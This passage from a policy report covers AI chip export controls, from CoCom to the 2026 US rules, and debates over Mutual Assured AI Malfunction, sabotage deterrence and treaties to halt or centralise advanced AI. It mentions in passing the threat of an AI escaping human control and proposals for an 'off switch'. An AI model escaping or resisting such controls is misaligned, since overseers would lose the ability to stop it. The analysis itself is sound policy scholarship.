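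Exceptions multiplied as relations with Moscow improved. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that members requested thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s. The Nixon administration let one American company sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve missile guidance.

The worst quarrel was over a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States banned sales of equipment for the pipeline and applied the ban to European companies that used American technology. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, complained of being "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to honour their contracts despite the ban, which did little harm to the Soviet Union.

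### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

Around 1980 an American spy ring told Moscow that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. A Soviet import agency then asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, for machines that could cut quieter propellers. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine had refused Soviet requests before, but Lind and Mastanduno say it reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment.

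In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines with nine axes each. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers to guide them. The companies told export officials that the machines had only two axes and would go to a civilian plant in Leningrad. No Japanese official questioned this, and at least some of the equipment went to a naval shipyard. The United States found out around 1985, and the public in 1987.

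Estimates of the damage varied. A Pentagon official put the cost of catching up with the quieter submarines at $25 billion to $30 billion, while Bown cites an estimate of $8 billion. Both figures are uncertain because Soviet engineers were also making submarines quieter by other means. The Japanese courts imposed a fine of $15,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the price of the four machines, which were worth $4 million to $5 million each.

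Toshiba worried much more about its American market. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol and called for a ban on the company's products. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, lengthened prison terms for offenders and promised to increase its export inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm.

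A 1988 American law then threatened foreign companies with import bans for future violations. Bown points out the drawback that harsher penalties for selling a listed item give allies more reason to keep it off the list. Under a unanimity rule, a single ally can block a listing.

CoCom's record is disputed. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". A former head of the Pentagon's control programme estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But the Pentagon later calculated, partly from documents from a Soviet defector, that the lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little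 reason to risk new methods, so stolen technology rarely spread. CoCom probably delayed Soviet progress somewhat, but the Soviet Union was unusually bad at using the technology it obtained.

### Wassenaar: everyone decides alone

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia but not China, and is not aimed at any particular country. Under its founding text, each member has "sole responsibility" for allowing or refusing a sale. Members share information and keep a common list, but each may sell a listed item to anyone its own laws allow.

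Wassenaar's members must still agree unanimously to change the control list, a rule that had slowed CoCom, but they no longer have the joint control over sales that had made the rule worthwhile. Russia blocked several additions to the list after invading Ukraine. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that a growing number of states and the European Union responded by controlling those items outside the arrangement. When the United States decided to restrict China's access to AI chips, it had no common body to work through.

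### Ten changes in four years

On 7 October 2022 the United States, acting alone, barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment and services needed to make them. Bown warned that Dutch and Japanese companies could take over the sales that American equipment makers lost, as had happened in the Cyril Bath case.

The Netherlands and Japan introduced controls on chipmaking machines in 2023. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress". Washington can apply its rules to foreign products made with American technology, as it did over the pipeline, and nearly all advanced chips and chipmaking machines rely on that technology. Japan avoided naming China in its rules. South Korea passed no such law, though its companies cut their sales to comply with the American law. China is the largest trading partner of Germany,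 Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whereas CoCom's members did at most a tenth of their trade with the Soviet bloc. The delay between the American and allied rules gave Chinese companies months to stockpile ASML's older machines.

The American rules have since changed direction several times.

| Date | American decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars sales of top AI chips and the tools to make them | Tighter |
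| October 2023 | Covers the slower chips Nvidia had designed for China, and requires licences for 43 more countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Adds high-speed memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Announces worldwide licensing, the "AI Diffusion Rule" | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | Restricts Nvidia's H20, another chip designed for China | Tighter |
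| May 2025 | Drops the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Considers sales of the faster H200 case by case | Looser |
| May 2026 | Says Chinese-owned companies abroad need licences | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Restricts renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

Nvidia helped get the controls loosened. It attacked the AI Diffusion Rule as soon as the Biden administration published it. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He argued that the United States was better off if Chinese developers depended on American chips than if they bought from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. That argument has some merit, but Nvidia also stood to lose billions of dollars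 from the controls.

Huang met President Trump shortly before the US government reversed its position on the H20. It is hard to say how much his lobbying mattered, because Beijing had restricted exports of minerals that American manufacturers needed and reportedly eased those limits in exchange for the reversal. Nvidia also agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

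### Chips that stay abroad

In 2023 Chinese developers could legally rent, from American cloud companies among others, the Nvidia chips they were forbidden to buy. Some also tried to get chips through their foreign subsidiaries. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule made such purchases possible, and a year later it was still unclear how many chips they had obtained this way.

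The government then said in guidance that Chinese-owned companies anywhere had needed a licence since 2023 (Quartz, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the same guidance let "bona fide" data centres keep running chips they already had, but did not define "bona fide".

The rule of 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a set limit. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations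 a second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s, enough to serve customers or run experiments but far too few to train a leading model.

The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to companies headquartered in the United States. The exemption may make enforcement easier, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Europeans suspected that CoCom's lists favoured American companies in a similar way.

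China has begun to control exports of its own AI. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to install a restricted model on computers overseas, though foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases would get a simpler licence. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

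If both sets of rules stand, a Chinese developer that wants to run a restricted model on a large cluster in Malaysia could need Beijing's permission to send the model, and the data centre could need Washington's permission to supply the chips. The Chinese draft could also aid cooperation, because a licensing system would give Beijing a way to stop the open releases that Ferguson's proposed pact would rule out.

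### Shortages, smuggling and substitutes

Chinese developers have felt the shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the chip bans, not money, were the company's main problem. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major model releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by a data-centre contractor, says that, based on the data, controls appear to have widened the American lead in computing power.

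Chinese models have stayed close to the leading ones despite the shortage. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled leading American ones though it used far fewer and weaker chips. Lind and Mastanduno think this suggests that scarcity may push Chinese engineers to innovate. But DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and could legally sell to China until late 2023. R1's success is therefore as much evidence of a gap in the controls as of Chinese ingenuity, and it doesn't show what DeepSeek would have built with more chips.

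Smuggling is harder to measure. Journalists traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached China illegally in the early months of Trump's second term. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates a much larger total, with restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts having reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). That is enough power for roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. Newer chips use more electricity, so the actual number could be smaller. Officials told another research group that a buyer can set up a shell company in days, while exposing it may take years.

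Substitution is slower but may matter more in the end. In 2023 Huawei surprised Washington with a phone that ran on a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip. SMIC, the manufacturer, later made 5-nanometre chips with ASML's older machines, though many of them were unusable. Huawei and other companies increasingly train models on Chinese chips alone. Lind and Mastanduno consider this the main difference from the Cold War, because Chinese companies are good at learning from foreign technology and Soviet ones were not.

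### Whether the actions add up

Export controls on AI chips do badly on the second test of coherence, which is whether the parties' actions cancel out. Many of the conflicting actions are the American government's own. Bown recalls that in 2019 and 2020 the Commerce Department was restricting chip sales to China while the president's trade negotiator was pressing Beijing to buy more chips. In January 2026 the administration made it easier for Chinese companies to install H200s in China, where the American government could do little if they misused them. Ten months later the administration made it harder for them to rent chips in countries such as Malaysia, where it has some chance of getting an operator to cut a customer off.

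The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is in charge of export controls, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the latest rule, according to the bureau's announcement (BIS 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan 2026) that this had never happened before. (The announcement refers to "super intelligence" chips, using the administration's name for all AI.)

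Allies have less reason to help than they did under CoCom. The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) argues that the United States once offset the costs of joining with economic benefits but now puts tariffs on the countries whose help it needs. Companies respond to the rules in ways that are often legal but defeat their purpose. Nvidia designed chips to fit just under each limit, and foreign manufacturers have a reason to design products without American parts. After the United States tightened its controls on satellites, American companies' share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005.

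There is less agreement about the remedy. Bown wants Washington to persuade its allies to adopt and enforce the same controls. Lind and Mastanduno advise against building a new CoCom, because a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides publicly, and some might refuse. They would keep the control list short and avoid punishing allies. The Dutch and Japanese cases give each view some support. Both governments eventually adopted controls, which suggests that coordination is possible, but they did so late and under pressure.

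### Time for safety, or a reason for distrust

Some supporters of chip controls want a military advantage and also hope that a longer American lead would let developers slow down for safety without being overtaken. The models of racing lend this hope some support. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows it is far ahead takes more precautions. In Gan's model, a pause is easier to keep when the follower has less compute, because the follower would need longer to catch up by cheating. Lifting the controls could also be a reward for accepting inspections, as sanctions relief was for Iran.

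However, the chip rules do not require American developers to spend the extra time on safety. These developers are racing one another as well as China, and an export ban does not slow the race among them. A pause would also need the agreement of the side that is behind, which the Soviet Union refused to give when it was behind. Controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would make its chips harder to count if a later agreement relied on tracking them through foreign suppliers.

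The loss of trust caused by the controls is difficult to measure. The controls did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting three times in 2026 or from agreeing to improve communication about AI risks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting on the day the remote-access rule took effect. But a friendly meeting requires little of either leader, and neither had to accept a limit on AI.

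The reversals may do more harm than the controls. If Washington kept a steady ban on a few items and stated clearly what would end it, Beijing would at least know what it could gain by cooperating. When Washington lifted the H20 restriction in a bargain over minerals, it gave Beijing reason to think that retaliation works and that American officials will trade away a security measure for commercial relief. Chinese companies cannot count on American chips staying available, so they have good reason to replace them even in years when the rules are loose. The United States then loses much of the trust it would lose under a strict policy, but delays China less.

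## Superintelligence Strategy: order through the threat of sabotage

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* described a harsher way to hold back a rival than denying it supplies through export controls. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data. They argued that no great power would sit by while a rival built superintelligence alone. The threatened power would warn that it would sabotage the rival's project, and would do so if the warning failed. They predicted that governments would act this way whether or not anyone recommended it. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), under which neither Cold War superpower could launch a nuclear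 attack without bringing about its own ruin.

If such a standoff held, rivals would keep to a common limit without signing an agreement. Their separate strategies would be compatible because each side feared the other.

### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

The plan put forward by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang addresses three dangers: a hostile state with overwhelming new weapons, terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer systems, and an AI that escapes human control. The plan has three parts. Deterrence means threatening to sabotage any project that might give one state a monopoly on superintelligence. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. Competitiveness means keeping one's own country from falling behind. Mazarr, one of the plan's main critics, works at RAND, an American research organisation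 that advises the US government. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr calls deterrence the linchpin of the plan.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would act against a rival's project to build superintelligence before it was complete, with anything from covert interference to open attack. A rival that kept control of a superintelligence might be able to disarm everyone else, while losing control of it would endanger everyone, including the rival's own allies. Other states would feel threatened either way, and they could not rely on a promise of peaceful use.

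Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to the first round of critics and stressed how much MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A country under MAIM acts first, as the United States did against Iran's nuclear programme, rather than responding to an attack that has already happened, as under MAD. They think the standoff will arise by default but must be maintained. They recommend that states tell one another which projects they will not tolerate, respond to violations in small steps before large ones, and agree on inspections. They also advise states not to "harden" their AI facilities against attack in ways that a rival might take as preparation for a bid for dominance.

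### The argument as three premises

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, gives the clearest version of the argument. Delaney assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China makes the threats.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development to prevent this.
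3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Two conclusions might follow, and critics have often confused them. One is a prediction that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. The other is a recommendation that people help both countries advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage, because that is the safest path.

Delaney gives the premises probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the ones before it hold. Multiplying them gives about a 25% chance that the prediction comes true. Putting each at 80% would still give only 51%. But the 25% probably understates how much the threat could matter. Delaney counts the second premise as true only if attacks set American development back by at least six months, so the prediction would fail if deterrence worked so well that the United States never rushed to build superintelligence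 and China never attacked.

### Would Beijing expect to be overpowered?

The first premise depends on the gap between the two countries, not on how good the American system is. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney gave several reasons the gap might stay small. China was only about six months behind in 2025, it could very likely steal an American model, and it could probably protect enough of its nuclear weapons to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a six-month lead could become enormous once AI systems do the research themselves. They call this recursive self-improvement an "intelligence recursion" and point out that most frontier developers are planning for it.

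Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive more slowly, through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Its discoveries would still need years of testing and manufacture before they changed the balance of power, so on this view neither country would face a single moment of defeat.

China's beliefs matter more here than who is right. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese thinking agree that Chinese experts see no such moment approaching and care as much about applying AI as about having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones, but an analyst can recognize that importance without accepting the dominance doctrine. Beijing could change its mind quickly. Ferguson thought Mythos had already given it reason to fear a crippling cyberattack.

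### Would it see the moment coming?

A government that accepted the first premise would still have to know when to act. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, doubts that it could. Spies can count chips and data centres, but those counts would not reveal a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. At least a dozen American companies work on frontier models, many at several sites, which makes them harder to monitor. A government that feared sabotage would also have strong reason to spread false information about its progress.

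Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is rushing to build superintelligence. Intelligence services would detect a real attempt 90% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. An alarm would then have only a 27% chance of being correct (0.018 ÷ 0.067), or 42% if the false alarm rate were halved. A government that attacked at every alarm would therefore mostly attack harmless projects, but waiting for certainty might mean acting too late.

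Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, since a false alarm could start a conflict even between governments that had never heard of MAIM. But false alarms will do more harm when a government has prepared to act on alarms.

They also expect inspections to improve what states know about each other's AI projects over time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to win the right to inspect, but a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations that it could detect only by inspecting. Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by arguing that deterrence can begin with ordinary spying, because security at most AI companies is so lax. That would work only until the companies improved their security, which they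 have good commercial reasons to do.

### Where is the line?

Hendrycks has proposed drawing the red line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human help. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a red line could be. The share of research that AI does will rise smoothly, so a developer can approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. A developer can also get closer without aiming to automate research, because a model that is better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too.

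Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Delaney adds that Russian pilots do not know exactly what would make NATO shoot them down, and that this uncertainty restrains them.

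The cyberattack example supports MAIM poorly, though, because Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy as an argument against MAIM. If vague threats of nuclear retaliation deter attacks on American infrastructure, they would also deter China from sabotaging American data centres. Everyone would also know if an attack had blacked out the power grid, however vague the earlier warnings, but no comparable event would show that AI research had become fully automatic.

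MIRI would draw the line earlier, at activities outsiders can observe, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. This would stop advanced AI well before it became dangerous, but it would also lose or delay some of its benefits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2023 that the members of an AI treaty should be willing to destroy a data centre that violated it. Under such a treaty, the parties would at least have agreed on the line beforehand.

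The pace of AI progress affects both problems. If progress is very fast, rivals have no time to notice and respond, while if it is slow, the gap may never grow large enough to justify an attack. MAIM makes most sense if the decisive stage lasts months to years. Delaney thinks this would give China time to react, and Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections support a stage of that length.

### How much would sabotage achieve?

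MIRI expects sabotage to slow a project without stopping it. In the strategy games its author had seen, the two sides regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept advancing. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are hard to hide or protect and that the supply of the best chips is fragile. Delaney adds that a government that suspected tampering might stop trusting its own models with military work, even if they still ran.

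The comparison with Iran in *Superintelligence Strategy* is less encouraging than the paper suggests, because the 2025 bombing shut out the inspectors and did not prevent another war. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary written days after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, raised a more basic problem. A state loses its project if it gives in to the threat of sabotage, and also if it defies the threat and is sabotaged, so it may as well take the chance and defy it.

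A simple calculation shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose a leading state values being the only one with superintelligence at 10, and a failed attempt at minus 1 for the wasted investment, or minus 10 if sabotage grows into a wider conflict. The table gives the chance of successful sabotage above which the state does better to give up the attempt.

| If sabotage succeeds, the leader loses | Giving up brings nothing | Giving up brings shared restraint, worth 4 |
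|---|---|---|
| 1 (the investment) | 91% | 55% |
| 10 (a wider conflict) | 50% | 30% |

If the only threat is to the AI project, sabotage has to be almost certain to work in order to deter. A threat of wider harm can deter with less certainty, but it moves from deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes it painful even if it succeeds. MIRI thinks MAIM would drift towards punishment, which is usually more likely to escalate.

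Offering the leader something in return lowers the requirement nearly as much. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI if it were worried enough to attack American projects, and that those limits would make it easier for Washington to slow down. Sabotage then works better for enforcing a bargain than for replacing one. Hendrycks and Khoja partly agree, since they call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They also argue that the threat is useful against a state determined to race, because protecting its projects would divert money and effort from research.

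### Would the threatened state harden its sites or strike first?

Wildeford and Delaney write that instead of giving in, a leader could protect its data centres, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a sabotage standoff without agreed red lines.

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy hardening, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of hostile intent. But developers need strong security against criminals and terrorists, and the nonproliferation part of the plan depends on it. Delaney notes that someone who favoured MAIM might advise American companies not to aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China could see what they were doing. But a weakness that lets in Chinese intelligence may also let in other intruders.

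The worse possibility is that a state strikes first. The AI Frontiers essay describes how this could happen even between governments that both wanted peace. Each suspects that the other will attack it once it looks close to superintelligence, and knows that the other suspects the same, so each has a reason to go first. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Countries that cannot sabotage a rival covertly have the fewest alternatives to striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a state with weak AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to being left behind, although they blame this on the race rather than on their proposal.

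*Against racing to AGI* predicts that any deterrence regime will be temporary, because better chips and methods will keep changing what an AGI project needs. Escalation then becomes quite plausible unless the rivals use the time deterrence gives them to reduce the threat they pose to each other. The paper does not reject deterrence altogether, because a race also raises the risk of war.

Whether MAIM is desirable depends on how these dangers compare. Delaney sets out three futures: the standoff ends in nuclear war, it leads to a joint slowdown, or China never attacks and the United States races ahead alone. Suppose an American official values a safe future under American dominance at 1, a safe future shared with China at 0.9, and either nuclear war or uncontrolled superintelligence at 0. If the slowdown would raise the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 80%, a peaceful standoff is worth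 0.72 and a race 0.5. The official should then prefer the standoff unless its chance of ending in nuclear war is above 31%. If the slowdown would raise the chance of solving alignment only from 80% to 90%, that limit drops to about 1%. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate how people who agree about China can still disagree about MAIM because they differ on how much a slowdown would help solve alignment.

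### The companies that own the targets

MAIM is a standoff between governments, yet in the United States private companies own most of what China would threaten. In 2025 Amazon invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure, Google $85 billion and Meta $72 billion, according to *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. These companies decide where to build, how well to protect their models and how much research to hand over to AI, so one of them could cross a Chinese red line without a decision by any official in Washington.

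Delaney acknowledges that treating the United States as a single actor is a simplification, and expects the government to take more control once sabotage begins. But by then deterrence would have failed. A threat can prevent a project only if it reaches someone with the power to stop it, and for now that person is often a chief executive who has no direct contact with the Chinese government. MIRI adds that officials may hesitate to restrain a company for fear of giving up their country's chance of winning.

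Companies would also have to build in remote places, limit their own defences, admit inspectors, and accept that a foreign government might destroy the facility anyway. Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion and its owner saw a 2% chance each year of losing it to an attack. The expected loss would be $200 million a year, and the owner would gladly spend part of that on the hardening that MAIM discourages. Chemical companies accepted inspectors partly because staying outside the treaty would have cost them export sales. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to show that companies intend to automate research, but they address their proposals to states and do not say what would make the companies cooperate.

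Sabotage could also harm these companies' customers, because a data centre that trains a dangerous model may be next to one that runs ordinary consumer services, or may run those services itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* recognises the risk of hitting the wrong data centre and calls for ways to tell them apart, which raises the problem of inspection again.

### Plans written for Washington

Without assuming a contest over a single decisive technology, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) asked what the United States should do in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*. They thought that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covered the short and medium term but that hardly anyone was working on a comprehensive national strategy. They described six archetypal strategies, each with a different main goal. The goals and risks in the table come from an AI-written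 summary of their paper, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, by Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. The last column gives the likely result if China adopted the same goal for itself.

| Main goal | A risk for the United States | If China did the same |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in frontier AI | Openly published models erode the lead | Only one can lead |
| Spread AI through the economy | Adoption is slow | Both can succeed |
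| Become the hub of the world's AI networks | Other countries resist dependence | Each gains at the other's expense |
| Make AI safe at home | Innovation slows | Each benefits from the other's success |
| Share the benefits among citizens | Inequality and distrust grow | Both can succeed |
| Share the benefits with the world | China wins over poorer countries | They compete for influence, but poorer countries gain |

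Only the goals that depend on being ahead of someone else clash. Mazarr and Agachi offered none of the six as a complete strategy, so the effect on China would depend largely on how Washington combined them.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would invest heavily in intelligence about AI, keep up in AI development, and make American society and its AI facilities harder to damage. The last element is the most important, and Mazarr compares it with the secure nuclear forces that made a first strike pointless in the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, make a similar case for resilience. Mazarr admits that promises alone would count for little between governments that trust each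 other so little. Resilience would also do nothing to slow a race, which matters much more if Hendrycks is right about recursion than if Mazarr is right about gradual progress.

CSIS goes further and rejects the fear behind MAIM. It recommends restraint, an established American school of strategy that favours trade and diplomacy over military commitments. On this view, China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten the survival of the United States, which has its own nuclear deterrent. Falling behind in AI would matter only if the gap were large enough to endanger the American homeland. CSIS therefore advises Washington to invest in chips, energy and data centres at home, use fewer trade restrictions against China, and rely on looser economic partnerships for what the United States cannot make.

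The argument is coherent for a country that sees AI mainly as a source of wealth. It is harder to apply to the danger of losing control of AI, which CSIS mentions when describing other people's views but does not build into the strategy. CSIS wants restraint in armies and alliances, but lighter regulation of AI so that American companies can keep growing. A Chinese official who believed the dominance doctrine would not be much reassured if the United States closed foreign bases while building data centres as fast as it could. CSIS also admits to a domestic conflict between a government that wants production inside the country and companies that want foreign markets, workers and data.

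RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was an attempt to find something all these camps could accept. It names two conditions for humanity to benefit from AI. People must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI systems, and rival powers need a security arrangement stable enough to let them build a world in which that is possible. Each condition depends on the other. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai welcomed the report for offering new ideas at a moment of impasse, which shows that the wording can appeal to some Chinese scholars, partly because it is so general. Supporters of MAIM and of resilience could both endorse the second condition yet give opposite advice about whether to harden a data centre.

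### Coherent alone, incoherent together

That disagreement about hardening shows how two national strategies, each sensible by itself, can together produce a crisis. Suppose Washington follows Mazarr's advice and protects its data centres so that nobody can gain by attacking them, while Beijing relies on being able to sabotage an American bid for dominance. As American defences improve, Beijing sees its means of protection disappearing, so the defences Washington built to make an attack pointless give Beijing a reason to attack while it still can.

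Two identical strategies can also clash. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short public version of the case for MAIM, describes it as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and to restrict rivals' ambitions. If Beijing stated the same aims, each government would be planning to keep an advantage over the other, but the argument for a stable standoff depends on both accepting that neither will have one.

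Governments may also lack a settled strategy of any kind. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, July 2025) described both countries' plans as still at an early stage, with rival American factions fighting over one decision at a time. The reversals over chip sales since then fit that description. A government that plans to answer a bid for dominance with sabotage needs to recognise such a bid, but it cannot easily tell whether a new American measure is part of one or the result of a quarrel in Washington.

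Two countries' strategies are sometimes more compatible when they differ. If Washington wanted the most capable models while Beijing cared mainly about using cheaper ones in factories and hospitals, both could get much of what they wanted. Mazarr's account suggests that this was roughly the position in early 2026. This compatibility would last only as long as Beijing believed that the best model was not worth fighting over, and *Superintelligence Strategy* advises governments to believe that it is worth fighting over.

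## Treaties to halt or centralise the most advanced AI

A threat of sabotage is less dangerous when both sides have agreed beforehand what would provoke it. A treaty could specify this and commit governments to the same limits and inspections. The strictest proposals would either allow only a single international body to develop the most advanced AI or ban everyone from developing it until researchers know how to do so safely. Either way, governments would have to know where the world's AI chips are and what they are computing.

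### One developer for the whole world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that governments jointly run the world's only advanced AI laboratory. Members would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Cloud-computing companies would enforce the ban, since they already record how much computing their customers use. Members would check one another's enforcement and refuse to export AI chips to countries that did not comply.

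The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and look for designs that people could understand and keep within known limits. It would build more capable models only after proving these safe. Its computers would stay off the internet, and all members would share discoveries such as new medicines.

Like the Baruch Plan, this proposal would take dangerous work out of national control. But a single laboratory lacks the protection that the 1946 consultants sought by spreading the plants across several countries. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore. They also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which might make faster progress on safety but would be harder to secure.

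They admit that safer designs may be less capable, so unsafe ones would win in open competition. They leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban. The enforcement plan also has a gap, because Google sells cloud computing and trains its own models, so it would be reporting on itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains draft text for a similar ban, with principles borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

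### Four scenarios and an off switch

MIRI, the research institute that criticised the sabotage strategy, wants a halt. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates the dangers of each.

| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
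| US government races to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the judgements of two people who already favoured a halt. Someone who expected alignment to be easy would lower most of the ratings in the first column, which would weaken the case for a halt.

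Their case for an "off switch" requires less agreement. The switch would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. A government that doubts the danger might still want one in case it changes its mind. It could not build one quickly in a crisis, because registering chips, training inspectors and designing monitoring equipment all take time.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers how governments could lose the option. Some obstacles are reversible, such as company lobbying or a government's refusal to admit inspectors. But governments can hardly make researchers forget a better training method, and they can't be sure that a dangerous model is gone. The leading open models take up about one terabyte, so no developer could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may also run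 on a few. A treaty made after such a model existed would have to control small clusters everywhere, so Barnett wants governments to prepare before they are sure they need to.

### What the draft agreement would require

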